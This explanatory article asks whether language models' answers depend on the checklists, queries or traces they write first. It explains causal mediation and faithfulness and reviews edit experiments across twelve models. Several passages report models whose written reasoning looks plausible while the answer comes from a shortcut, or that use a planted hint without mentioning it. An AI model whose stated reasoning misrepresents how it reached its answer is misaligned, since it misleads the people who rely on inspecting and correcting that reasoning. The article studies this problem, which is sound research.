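# Do language models' answers depend on their structured intermediate steps?

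## What structured intermediate steps are, and what it means for an answer to depend on them

A large language model writes by continuing a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People who use these models to grade exams, check facts, read clinical notes or predict a program's output often ask the model to fill in something with a fixed layout before it answers: a checklist, a scoring rubric, a database query, or an execution trace (a line-by-line record of the values a program holds as it runs). This is called schema-guided reasoning. The schema is the template that sets which fields the model must fill in and in what order. What the model writes into the template is a structured intermediate representation, or structure for short. Its fixed format distinguishes it from a chain of thought, which is free-form reasoning text that models also write before answering.

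Suppose a teacher has asked why a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one on the same winter morning. She gives the model the question, a student's answer and a blank checklist with one mark per item. The model writes:

- States that both benches are at the same temperature: True
- States that metal conducts heat better than wood: True
- States that heat flows from the body into the bench: False
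- Links the feeling of cold to how fast heat leaves the skin: True
- Grade: 3

The grade follows from the checklist by a decision rule, a fixed procedure for deriving the answer that a structure implies. Here the rule is to count the items marked True. In the usual notation, X is the input (the question, the student's answer and the blank checklist), M is the structure and Y is the answer. M stands for mediator, something through which a cause affects an outcome.

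The teacher reads the checklist and disagrees with the third line. The student wrote that the bench "sucks the warmth out of you", which she thinks is close enough. She changes False to True, asks the model to write the grade again, and expects a 4. Whether she gets a 4 depends on how the model arrived at the 3.

*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) describes structured output of this general kind as a default mechanism for labelling data and extracting information with language models. *LLM StructCore* (2026) applies schema-guided reasoning to a 134-item form about patients with breathlessness. The model has to go through nine clinical domains in a fixed order, starting with demographics and vital signs, and follow a checklist within each domain so that it doesn't skip the rarer items.

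Structured steps are appealing partly for their reliability, since other software can read a form far more easily than an essay. They can also improve accuracy. Lin had models sort short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, whose definitions were in the schema. Adding a required reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points wherever a model had room to improve. GPT-4.1 went from 77% to 98%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 54% to 78%.

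But the teacher wants control, and so do many others. According to Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, practitioners expect to steer the outcome by inspecting, editing and overriding these structures. If a doctor corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist, for example, the diagnosis should change to match. Some developers explicitly promise a close link between the reasoning and the answer. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), which trains models to write their reasoning as a graph before they answer, presents its method as ensuring that the two are logically consistent.

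### The input stays in view

An edited checklist might fail to move the grade, and the reason lies in how the model produces the grade. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. By the time the model reaches "Grade:", the text before that point holds the question, the student's answer and the completed checklist, and all of it is available for computing the next token. The probability that the model writes the structure m and then the answer y is therefore

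$$P(m, y \mid x) = P(m \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, m).$$

The difficulty arises because the last factor is conditioned on x. If it were P(y | m), the grade could come only from the checklist.

Information in these models flows from earlier text to later text. A field that comes after the model's answer can't affect it, which is why designers put the reasoning first. *SEAR* (2026), a system for evaluating requests that pass through a language-model gateway, makes a free-text reasoning field the first property in its schema, so that the model writes it before the fields that need judgement. This order allows the structure to affect the model's answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. The student's answer is also earlier text, and attention, the mechanism that fetches information from earlier positions, can draw on it directly instead of on the structure.

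Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* that left-to-right generation lets every later token depend on every earlier one, but a trained model may in effect use only some of those connections on a particular task. The architecture therefore allows a model to learn either to count the Trues and disregard the student's answer from then on, or to grade the student's answer directly.

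### Three causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. An arrow from A to B means that changing A from outside can change B even if everything else in the graph stays the same.

In the chain X → M → Y, the student's answer (X) determines the checklist (M), and the checklist determines the grade (Y).

In the common-cause graph, arrows run from X (the student's answer) to both M (the checklist) and Y (the grade), but no arrow connects M to Y. The model in effect judges the student's answer first, then writes a checklist and a grade that both fit that judgment. Erasing the checklist or filling it with nonsense would not change the grade. Bao and colleagues describe a model that follows this graph as explaining, and one that follows the chain graph as reasoning.

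In the full connection all three arrows are present: X to M, M to Y and X to Y. This is the graph that the formula above describes if nothing drops out of it. (Bao and colleagues also list a case they call isolation, in which neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer, and then leave it aside.)

If the chain is the right graph, the structure is a causal bottleneck. The input influences the answer only through the structure, so the answer always follows the structure. If the full connection is the right graph, the structure is a contextual signal, which shifts the answer but competes with other influences, chiefly the input itself. The arrow from the input X straight to the answer Y is the direct path. Under the common-cause graph, the input affects the answer only through the direct path, and the structure has no effect on the answer.

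The full connection includes graders that depend on their steps to very different degrees. A grader that follows its checklist 99 times in 100 has the same three arrows as one that follows it once in 100. A model can also use both routes at once. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work which found a shortcut and the step-by-step procedure running in parallel inside a model and converging in its later layers. Bao and colleagues sorted models by graph for each task, but for a teacher with an edited checklist, the strength of each arrow matters more.

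### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), he worked them out for cases where effects don't simply add.

Suppose a model grades two student answers to the bench question. It marks one checklist item True for the weak answer and gives it a 1, then marks all four True for the strong answer and gives it a 4. We then swap the two checklists and let the model write a new grade for each answer. The table shows the grades from three imaginary graders, one for each graph.

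| Student's answer | Checklist | Chain | Common cause | Full connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weak | its own (1 True) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| strong | its own (4 True) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| strong | the weak answer's (1 True) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| weak | the strong answer's (4 True) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The total effect is the change in the grade when the strong answer replaces the weak one and the checklist changes with it. This is 4 − 1 = 3 marks for every grader.

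The direct effect is the change in grade when we replace the weak answer with the strong one but keep the weak answer's checklist. The full-connection grader's grade rises from 1 to 2, so its direct effect is 1. The direct effect is 0 for the chain grader and 3 for the common-cause grader.

The indirect effect is the change in score from replacing only the checklist while keeping the weak answer. The full-connection grader's score rises from 1 to 3, so its indirect effect is 2. The indirect effect is 3 for the chain grader and 0 for the common-cause grader.

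In symbols, let x* be the weak answer, x the strong one, and $M_x$ the structure that the model writes for x. The subscripts on Y show what the experimenter sets, and E is the average over cases:

$$\text{total} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{direct} = E[Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[Y_{x^*,\,M_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

In the table, the direct and indirect effects of the full-connection grader add up to the total, 1 + 2 = 3. Pearl shows that this holds in linear models and can fail elsewhere. Suppose the grader gives the weak answer only a 2 when it comes with the strong answer's checklist. The indirect effect falls to 1, while the direct effect is still 1 and the total is still 3. The remaining mark comes from combining a good answer with a good checklist, because this grader gives high marks only when both are good. The total always equals the direct effect minus the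 indirect effect of the reverse switch, from strong back to weak. Here the reverse indirect effect is 2 − 4 = −2, so the total is 1 − (−2) = 3.

A claim such as "70% of the answer comes from the checklist" needs careful reading. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) scores how far an answer depends on the written reasoning and defines the "bypass" part as one minus that score, so the two parts add up to one by definition.

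The direct effect above keeps M at the value it would naturally have had for x*. The experimenter can instead set M to a value she chooses, which gives what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, and the two effects can differ. His example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. A patient might take aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug might work for him only in combination with aspirin. The first kind of direct effect is then zero, because it keeps his aspirin at the untreated level, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives him aspirin regardless, because the drug then works.

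A grader could have the same quirk if it copied the total from the checklist unless every item was True, and in that case graded from the student's answer instead. Swapping the two student answers would change nothing with the weak answer's checklist in place, so the natural direct effect would be zero, but the swap would change the grade with a perfect checklist in place. For the structure to be a bottleneck, the direct effect must be zero whatever the structure contains. It must also be zero in each individual case, since gains and losses can cancel to give an average of zero.

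Pearl points out that measuring the natural direct effect would require testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. This is easier with a language model, because a researcher can run it on both inputs, copy the structure from one run into the other, and record the answer.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) did this with free-form reasoning. One question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. They had GPT-4 write a variant with Neptune in place of Vulcan, and collected reasoning for both versions. The Vulcan reasoning focuses on the different elements the gods represent, and the Neptune reasoning on their similar roles. Pairing the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning gives the indirect effect, and pairing the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning gives the direct effect. They measured both as lost accuracy.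 On grade-school maths problems, ChatGPT lost 56 points when they swapped the reasoning and only 1 when they swapped the question, which is close to a chain from question to reasoning to answer. GPT-4 lost 21 and 30 points respectively on the same benchmark. Both models are long out of date, but it is striking that two models from one company differed so much on the same kind of task.

### Why agreement is not evidence of dependence

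The first two rows of the table show ordinary use, where nobody has changed the checklist. The three graders can't be told apart in these rows, because each one's grade always matches its checklist's count. This is true even of the common-cause grader, whose checklist has no effect on the grade, because its checklist and grade both come from the same student's answer. Even a million unchanged runs with perfect agreement would not distinguish the three graders.

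Somov and colleagues make this point about self-consistency, their term for a match between the model's answer and the answer that its own structure implies. Even when the two match, the model could have reached Y through a shortcut from X that happens to agree with M. A promise of consistency between reasoning and answer, like the one in *From Chains to Graphs*, therefore concerns the first two rows.

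Better accuracy doesn't show how an answer depends on the steps either. In Lin's experiment, writing the reasoning field clearly changed the answers, but that is consistent with both a full connection and a chain. The improvement may not even have come from the field's content, since Bao and colleagues mention earlier work in which models solved algorithmic tasks with filler tokens in place of reasoning steps.

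The graders come apart only in the bottom two rows, and those rows exist only if someone creates them. A full test has two halves:

1. Change M and leave X alone. Y should follow.
2. Change X and leave M alone. Y should stay where it is.

The chain grader passes both halves and the common-cause grader fails both. The full-connection grader moves part of the way each time.

Somov and colleagues give a real example of the first half. A student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom, and the model, Qwen-3 8B, marked seven of eight checklist items True and scored the answer 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to False, left the question and the student's answer unchanged, and had the model continue from the edited checklist. It then gave a score of 6. This was the right result for that edit, but many more edits are needed to draw any conclusion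 about the model.

When a decision rule gives one correct answer for each structure, an answer follows an edit only if it matches what the rule gives for the edited structure. A grade of 5 would also have been a change, but the wrong one. If the grade matched the count for every possible checklist and student answer, it would depend on the checklist alone, and the second half of the test would be redundant. But nobody can try every pair, and real models don't always match the count. When a grade fails to follow an edit, the first half alone can't show whether the student's answer influenced the grade or the model miscounted. The second half helps distinguish the two, because the student's answer's influence would make grades change when that answer changes, while random miscounts wouldn't produce this pattern.

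Studies also differ in what they count as "changing X", which limits how far their results can be compared. Bao and colleagues ran both halves of the test on free-form reasoning. To change the reasoning, they substituted correct worked solutions, replaced the numbers with random digits or, in logic problems, negated the last third of the assertions. To change the input, they paraphrased the instruction or planted a hint towards a wrong answer, but kept the question the same. A model could pass this second half, giving the same answer despite the hints and rewording, while still working that answer out from the question and ignoring the reasoning it had just written. Paul and colleagues swapped the question, which is a harder test of the direct path from question to answer.

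### The front-door condition

Papers on this subject often borrow a further idea from Pearl, the front-door criterion, and it is easy to misapply. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, introduced it for a problem in which nobody can run an experiment. Researchers want to know whether smoking causes lung cancer, but all they have is records, and a hidden gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. If they can also measure tar in the lungs, there is a way around the gene. They estimate the effect of smoking on tar, then the effect of tar on cancer, and combine the two:

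$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\, P(x').$$

Here do(x) means setting X to x from outside rather than observing it, and m is the amount of tar. The inner sum averages over smokers and non-smokers in their actual proportions, which removes the distortion the gene causes.

The formula needs three conditions. M must intercept every directed path from X to Y. No back-door path (a connection through a shared cause) may link X and M. And X must block every back-door path between M and Y. The first condition matters most. In the smoking example, Pearl says, one has to believe that smoking affects lung cancer only through tar. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) calls this condition "complete mediation", and for a language model it is the same as a causal bottleneck.

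Somov and colleagues describe their set-up as a front-door structure, but in the same sentence they have the model predict Y from both X and M. A model that still receives X as input has a direct path from X to Y, so the design doesn't meet the first front-door condition, that X affects Y only through M. Training might have left the direct path unused, but that is a hypothesis, and their experiments make more sense as a test of the condition than as an application of it. This matters little, because researchers who can set M themselves don't need the front-door formula.

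*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) studies a test for complete mediation that works from records, without any editing. It checks whether X still helps to predict Y once M (and perhaps some other variables) is known. The test jointly assesses the absence of a direct effect and the conditions that make the indirect effect possible to estimate. The result concerns only outcomes under mediator values that the data contain, which is a serious limit for language models. On unedited logs where the grade always agrees with the checklist, all three imaginary graders would pass, because the student's answer adds nothing once the checklist is known. The crossed pairs that would expose the common-cause grader never occur in such logs. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* lists as a separate condition that the mediator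 values in use must occur under both treatments. With a language model, the simple way to meet this condition is to edit the mediator.

### Faithfulness

Researchers in this area usually call a structure or explanation "faithful" if it matches the model's actual computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and most later work starts from this definition. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A neat checklist with sensible entries is plausible whichever graph produced it. They therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness. They also warn against assuming that a method is interpretable by design before anyone has tested it.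 A fixed format can easily lead people to make that assumption.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates the model, so it loses information, and one can always find an input on which the two differ. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead for which models, and on which tasks or inputs, an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

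Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break the idea into four requirements. Causal relevance means that the individual steps affect the answer, so a step fails this requirement if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence means that the conclusion rests on the reasoning and not on some hidden factor. In their example, a model is calculating the perimeter of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may copy the 32 into its last step and its conclusion without mentioning the hint. Completeness means that the reasoning discloses all the critical causes of the answer. Soundness means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

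For a checklist, the first half of the test above covers relevance and dependence. The second half covers completeness, because if the answer changes while the checklist stays the same, the change has a cause that the checklist omits. Barez and colleagues say soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. For example, a grade of 3 that comes from counting three wrongly marked items is faithful even though it is wrong.

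Somov and colleagues use a narrower definition that suits structures well. They call a model faithful if its final decision causally depends on the structure, so that task-relevant changes to M bring corresponding changes in Y. Because the decision rule gives the right answer after every edit, one can count how often the model's answer matches it. This answers the teacher's question about her edited checklist, but it reveals little about the computation inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies, of which this is one, rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Somov and colleagues conclude that the structures of current models work as "influential context", which corresponds to a fully connected graph.

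## Testing dependence by editing the structure

Researchers edited models' free-form reasoning well before anyone edited checklists. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had the model write 100 samples of reasoning for each question, then changed the samples in four ways. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. They also reworded the reasoning, and they replaced all of it with rows of dots.

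The results depended heavily on the questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Lanham and colleagues also plotted how often the model gave the same final answer when its reasoning was cut short, and used the area above that curve as a score. A score of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. AQuA scored 0.44 and the easiest science questions scored 0.02. The inserted mistakes produced nearly the same ranking, with scores of 0.52 and 0.07. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same and the dots did not improve it, so the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from particular phrasing or extra computing time.

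Greater dependence on the reasoning also did not always mean a greater gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil service exams, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only set where answers depended more on the reasoning.

In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues left the reasoning alone and instead planted cues in the input, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) summarise the finding that such cues can bias the reasoning while it still looks plausible. The online essay *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* also describes an experiment on arithmetic word problems in which Gao (2023) shifted a number in an intermediate step by up to 3 in either direction. Some GPT models still reached the correct answer.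 The essay concludes that these early results together rule out a pure chain from question to reasoning to answer.

### Why free-form text makes a poor test

An example from Lanham and colleagues shows the problem with editing prose. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model must calculate what percentage of the whole population owns at least four. It multiplies the two numbers, gets 7.2%, and picks that option. Lanham and colleagues then insert a mistake into its reasoning, changing 24% to 20%. The model continues with the wrong number, gets 6%, which is not one of the options, and picks 4.67%.

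Lanham and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing the option closest to its result, 6. But 7.2 is closer to 6 (1.2 away) than 4.67 is (1.33 away). A model that followed the mistaken reasoning and then chose the nearest option would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have counted it as ignoring its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been. The model also goes on reasoning after the mistake, so it may notice the error and repair it. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts false reasoning into the output of reasoning models, counts a response as faithful if the model openly corrects the inserted reasoning, and as unfaithful if it silently moves on to a different conclusion.

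Cutting and corrupting the text of intermediate steps remained the usual way to test faithfulness, according to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026). These methods can show that an answer changed, but usually not whether the new answer is correct. Pan and Pan point out that natural-language tasks generally have no unique, verifiable answer after an edit. Somov and colleagues built their experiment around a checklist with a decision rule because it does have such an answer.

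### Four tasks with a computable answer

The first version of their study, from March 2026, covered eight models and three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They later expanded it to twelve models and four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Input | Structure | How the structure implies an answer | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem | exam question and student's answer | checklist of 6–8 items | count the items marked True | 1,233 |
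| AVeriTeC | claim, with questions and evidence | 1–7 questions marked True or False | verdict of Supported or Refuted | 178 |
| TabFact | statement and table | query in a small formal language | run the query on the table | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | short Python function and its input | execution trace of 3–15 steps | finish the calculation from the trace | 788 |

*Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* (2024), by Sonkar, Ni and colleagues, describes a dataset of 1,264 student answers to four exam questions from a college chemistry course. The answers average 120 words. Teaching assistants marked each answer against a rubric, item by item. *Autorubric* (2026) lists 8, 6, 7 and 6 items for the four rubrics, excluding columns that only flag errors or blank answers.

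In the original data, each rubric item carries its own number of points. Somov and colleagues replace these points with a plain count of items. One question's rubric has an item for correctly explaining a relationship and another for partially explaining it, and the count gives both items equal credit. The resulting grades are strange, but any fixed rule will do for testing whether a model follows its checklist. The instructions are more of a problem, because they describe the checklist as having "weights" before telling the model to count.

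The fact-checking task draws on *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real claims that 50 organisations had checked. The model receives a claim and a list of questions about it, each with an explanation based on evidence. It marks each question True (yes) or False (no) and then gives a verdict. The original dataset has four verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence and one for too little evidence, and its development set has 500 claims, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025), a paper on a fact-checking system. Somov and colleagues use only two verdicts and 178 claims.

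In TabFact, the model reads a table and a statement about it, translates the statement into a query, and reports the query's result. For the statement that a football team won more than ten matches, the query could be `greater{count{filter_eq{all_rows; Result; win}}; 10}=True`, which selects the rows for wins, counts them, and checks whether the count is greater than 10. If the table shows twelve wins, the query returns True. Replacing `greater` with `less` makes it return False.

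Each CRUXEval task is to predict the output of a small program. In one example, the program sets x to 3 and y to 4 and returns y times 2, so the output is 8. The trace records the values of x and y line by line. The researchers change the last entry from y = 4 to y = 7, so the trace now implies an output of 14.

### Putting the edit into the model's own reply

The experiment starts with an ordinary run, in which the model fills in the structure and answers. If the structure was wrong but in the expected format, the researchers make a correction edit, replacing it with the correct structure from the dataset. If it was right, they make a counterfactual edit, changing it so that it implies a different answer.

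The model then receives the same input again, with the edited structure placed at the beginning of its own reply. On RiceChem the inserted text ends with "Final grade (0-8):", and the model only has to supply a number. Nothing shows that someone else edited the checklist, so if the model doesn't follow the edit, the reason can't be that it took the checklist for a second opinion from the user. But the model also can't object by writing "the third item looks wrong, so I'm grading the answer directly". *RFEval* counts such an open correction as faithful, whereas this test counts a model that silently makes the same correction as failing.

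In the silicon example from the previous section, Qwen-3 8B lowered a grade from 7 to 6 after a counterfactual edit to its checklist. The model's original checklist had matched the teaching assistants' exactly. The researchers then changed the item "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy" to False. The student had explained the relationship with a formula, but the model followed the edited checklist even though it could still read the explanation.

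The other printed example is a correction. Another student had answered the same question less well, writing mostly about shielding and saying that the fifth electron feels the same positive charge as the others. Qwen-3 8B marked four items True:

- the student cites the decrease in repulsion between electrons
- the fifth electron feels a higher core charge
- the fifth electron has a smaller radius
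- the student correctly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy

The model then gave a grade of 6. The teaching assistants had accepted only the repulsion and the smaller radius. When the researchers put in the assistants' checklist, the model wrote 2, the correct count.

The correction worked, changing the score by four marks. The model's original checklist supports a score of 4, since four items are True and the rule in the instructions is to count them, though Somov and colleagues write that it "supports 6.0". The model either miscounted or took the 6 from somewhere else, perhaps the student's answer.

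### The three rates

Let N be the number of cases, $\hat{m}_i$ the structure that the model writes in case i, $\hat{y}_i$ its answer, and C the decision rule. Let $a_i$ record whether the model's answer in case i matches its own unedited structure:

$$a_i = \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = C(\hat{m}_i)\right]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The self-consistency rate is the share of cases with such a match:

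$$F_{ID} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{N}$$

ID is short for "in-distribution", meaning the kind of text the model produces on its own. Now let $b_i$ be 1 if the model's new answer matches the edited structure, and 0 otherwise. The strong faithfulness rate requires a match both times:

$$F_{Strong} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, b_i$$

The post-edit rate, F_OOD (for "out-of-distribution"), requires a match only after the edit. Finally, the gap is

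$$\Delta = F_{ID} - F_{Strong}.$$

This is the share of all cases in which the model agreed with its own structure and then failed to follow the edited one.

In the silicon example with the grade of 7, the model passes on every count. In the other example the rule gives 4 before the edit and the model wrote 6, so the case fails self-consistency. After the edit the rule gives 2 and the model wrote 2. The case therefore adds to the post-edit rate but not to the strong rate, even though the model did exactly what a teacher would want from it. (If the scoring program treated the case as the paper's text does, it counted as a full success, and the RiceChem figures would be slightly too favourable. A single example can't settle that.)

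### What the edits did

The table below gives each model's self-consistency rate followed by its strong faithfulness rate. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 → 0.17 | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.11 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.13 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 → 0.22 | 0.72 → 0.41 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
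| Falcon-3 3B | 0.43 → 0.25 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.23 → 0.14 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.65 | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.48 → 0.16 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 → 0.55 | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.22 → 0.15 | 0.46 → 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.31 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 → 0.27 | 0.51 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 0.32 → 0.22 |
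| Qwen-3 14B | 0.82 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.46 | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.43 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.74 → 0.16 |

The table below shows averages over the twelve models. The last column divides the gap by the self-consistency rate, a calculation Somov and colleagues do not make.

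| Benchmark | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap | Gap ÷ F_ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 28% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 35% |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 25% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 51% |

(For AVeriTeC, Somov and colleagues report averages of 0.72 and 0.49 where this table has 0.70 and 0.46. Their figures match the average of the other eleven models without Qwen-3 235B.)

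The teacher can easily check whether a model's answer agrees with its structure. The last column gives how often, when the two agree at first, the new answer fails to match after she edits the structure. On these figures, this happens a little over a quarter of the time for chemistry grades and half the time for program outputs, which is far too often for the structure to be a reliable causal bottleneck.

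The answer also follows the edit far too often for a structure that has no effect. On RiceChem it did so in 72% of the self-consistent cases, far more often than if a model picked at random from the nine possible grades. Even on CRUXEval it did so in 49% of such cases. Some of those CRUXEval successes may have come from the program itself, since a corrected trace implies the true output, but in the counterfactual example a model can reach 14 only by using the altered value. Of the causal graphs in the previous section, the full connection fits these numbers best.

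Failure rates varied widely around the averages, both between models and between benchmarks. On RiceChem, Llama-3.1 70B failed after the edit in only 9% of its self-consistent cases, while Llama-3.2 3B failed in 82%. Qwen-3 235B, the largest model in the study, failed in about 15% of its self-consistent cases on RiceChem and TabFact but in 78% on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, so whether it counts as faithful depends on the task.

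### Why the smallest gap misleads

TabFact's raw gap is only 7 percentage points, against 18 to 24 for the other benchmarks. But a gap can't be larger than the self-consistency rate, which averages 0.29 on TabFact, so the small gap is weak evidence that models follow their queries well.

A model can score well on the gap because it rarely agreed with its own query before the edit. On TabFact, Gemma-2 2B agreed in only 4% of cases and stopped agreeing in half of those after the edit, which gives a gap of 0.02. Qwen-3 235B agreed in 66% and stopped agreeing in about a seventh of those, for a gap of 0.10. Llama-3.2 3B never agreed with its query, so its gap was zero.

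Dividing by the self-consistency rate fixes this, but it brings a selection effect with it. Pan and Pan analyse a closely related problem, in which researchers measure faithfulness only on questions that the model got right. Their formula carries over if S records whether the model was self-consistent (1 for yes, 0 for no) and A whether it followed the edit:

$$P(A=1 \mid S=1) - P(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,S)}{P(S=1)}$$

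The left side is the follow rate among self-consistent cases minus the follow rate among all cases. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if self-consistency and following the edit tend to occur together. On TabFact, models followed the edit in 75% of self-consistent cases but 48% of all cases. On RiceChem, the figures are 72% and 58%. Self-consistent cases are evidently easier in some way, perhaps because the checklist is shorter or the query is simpler. The failure rates of 25% to 51% therefore apply only to self-consistent cases. Over all cases, the answer failed to match the edited structure 42% of the time on RiceChem and 70% on CRUXEval.

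### Decision rules that need more than the structure

Somov and colleagues say they chose tasks in which a deterministic rule computes the answer from the structure. Only RiceChem fits this description exactly, since anyone can count the Trues without seeing the student's answer.

For AVeriTeC, the published instructions require only that the verdict be Supported or Refuted "based on the filled checklist", without specifying how to get from the answers to the verdict. Whether a True counts for or against a claim depends on the wording. For example, a True next to "Did the mayor raise parking fees in 2019?" supports the claim that she raised them but refutes the claim that she never did. With several questions, the model also has to determine whether one False is enough to refute the claim. The prompt's worked examples may convey a rule, but a model would have to infer it. For the original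 dataset, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had people write a justification of how the evidence for each claim led to the verdict, which suggests that this step isn't mechanical. Some of the AVeriTeC failures could therefore be reasonable disagreements with the researchers' rule.

On TabFact and CRUXEval, the rule for deriving the answer from the intermediate structure is precise, but it needs part of the input. Running a query requires the table, and a reader can get 14 from the trace ending in y = 7 only by seeing in the program that the last line doubles y. Even a perfectly faithful model would give a different answer if the table changed while the query stayed the same, so the input must have some direct effect on the answer. A bottleneck can therefore require at most that the statement affects the answer only through the query. But to apply the rule, the model has to look back at the input,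 where it can also see the original statement or the rest of the program.

RiceChem is therefore the cleanest test, and its 28% is the most reliable figure. But it also includes simple counting errors, which the researchers examined separately by giving the calculation to an external tool.

### Unreadable outputs

The researchers extract the structure and the answer from the model's text by simple pattern matching. If a model writes its answer in an unexpected way, the program may miss it, and the case may wrongly count as unfaithful.

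Several results suggest that this happened. TabFact has two possible answers, so random guesses would agree with the query about half the time, but Gemma-2 2B agreed only 4% of the time. Somov and colleagues attribute the low TabFact rates to an unstable relation between query and answer, but instability should push the rate towards 50%. To score that low, a model must either produce output that the program can't use or systematically give the opposite of the query's result. Both seem possible. Small models may well write malformed queries. And the query language requires every query to end in "=True" or "=False", so a model that judges a statement false might write a query ending in "=False", whose result is True, and then report False as its verdict.

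Llama-3.2 3B is an even clearer case. Its accuracy on TabFact was 0.28 without writing a query and 0.00 when it had to write one first. Qwen-3 235B got 40% of AVeriTeC verdicts right under the standard instructions and 0% under the most forceful version. A model this capable would not misjudge every claim on a two-way question. In the appendix on fine-tuning, Somov and colleagues traced some unstable results to models that didn't keep to the output format.

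It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because unreadable answers after the edit make the gap too large, while unreadable answers before it lower the self-consistency rate and can make the gap too small, as on TabFact. Pan and Pan, who faced the same difficulty, scored missing and unreadable answers as failures in their main analysis. When they left those answers out in a second analysis, the effect they were studying shrank for every model but didn't vanish. They also cite Young (2026), in which a pattern-matching program and a language-model judge classified the same data and got rates of 74.4% and 69.7%, a difference large enough to reverse the ranking of the models.

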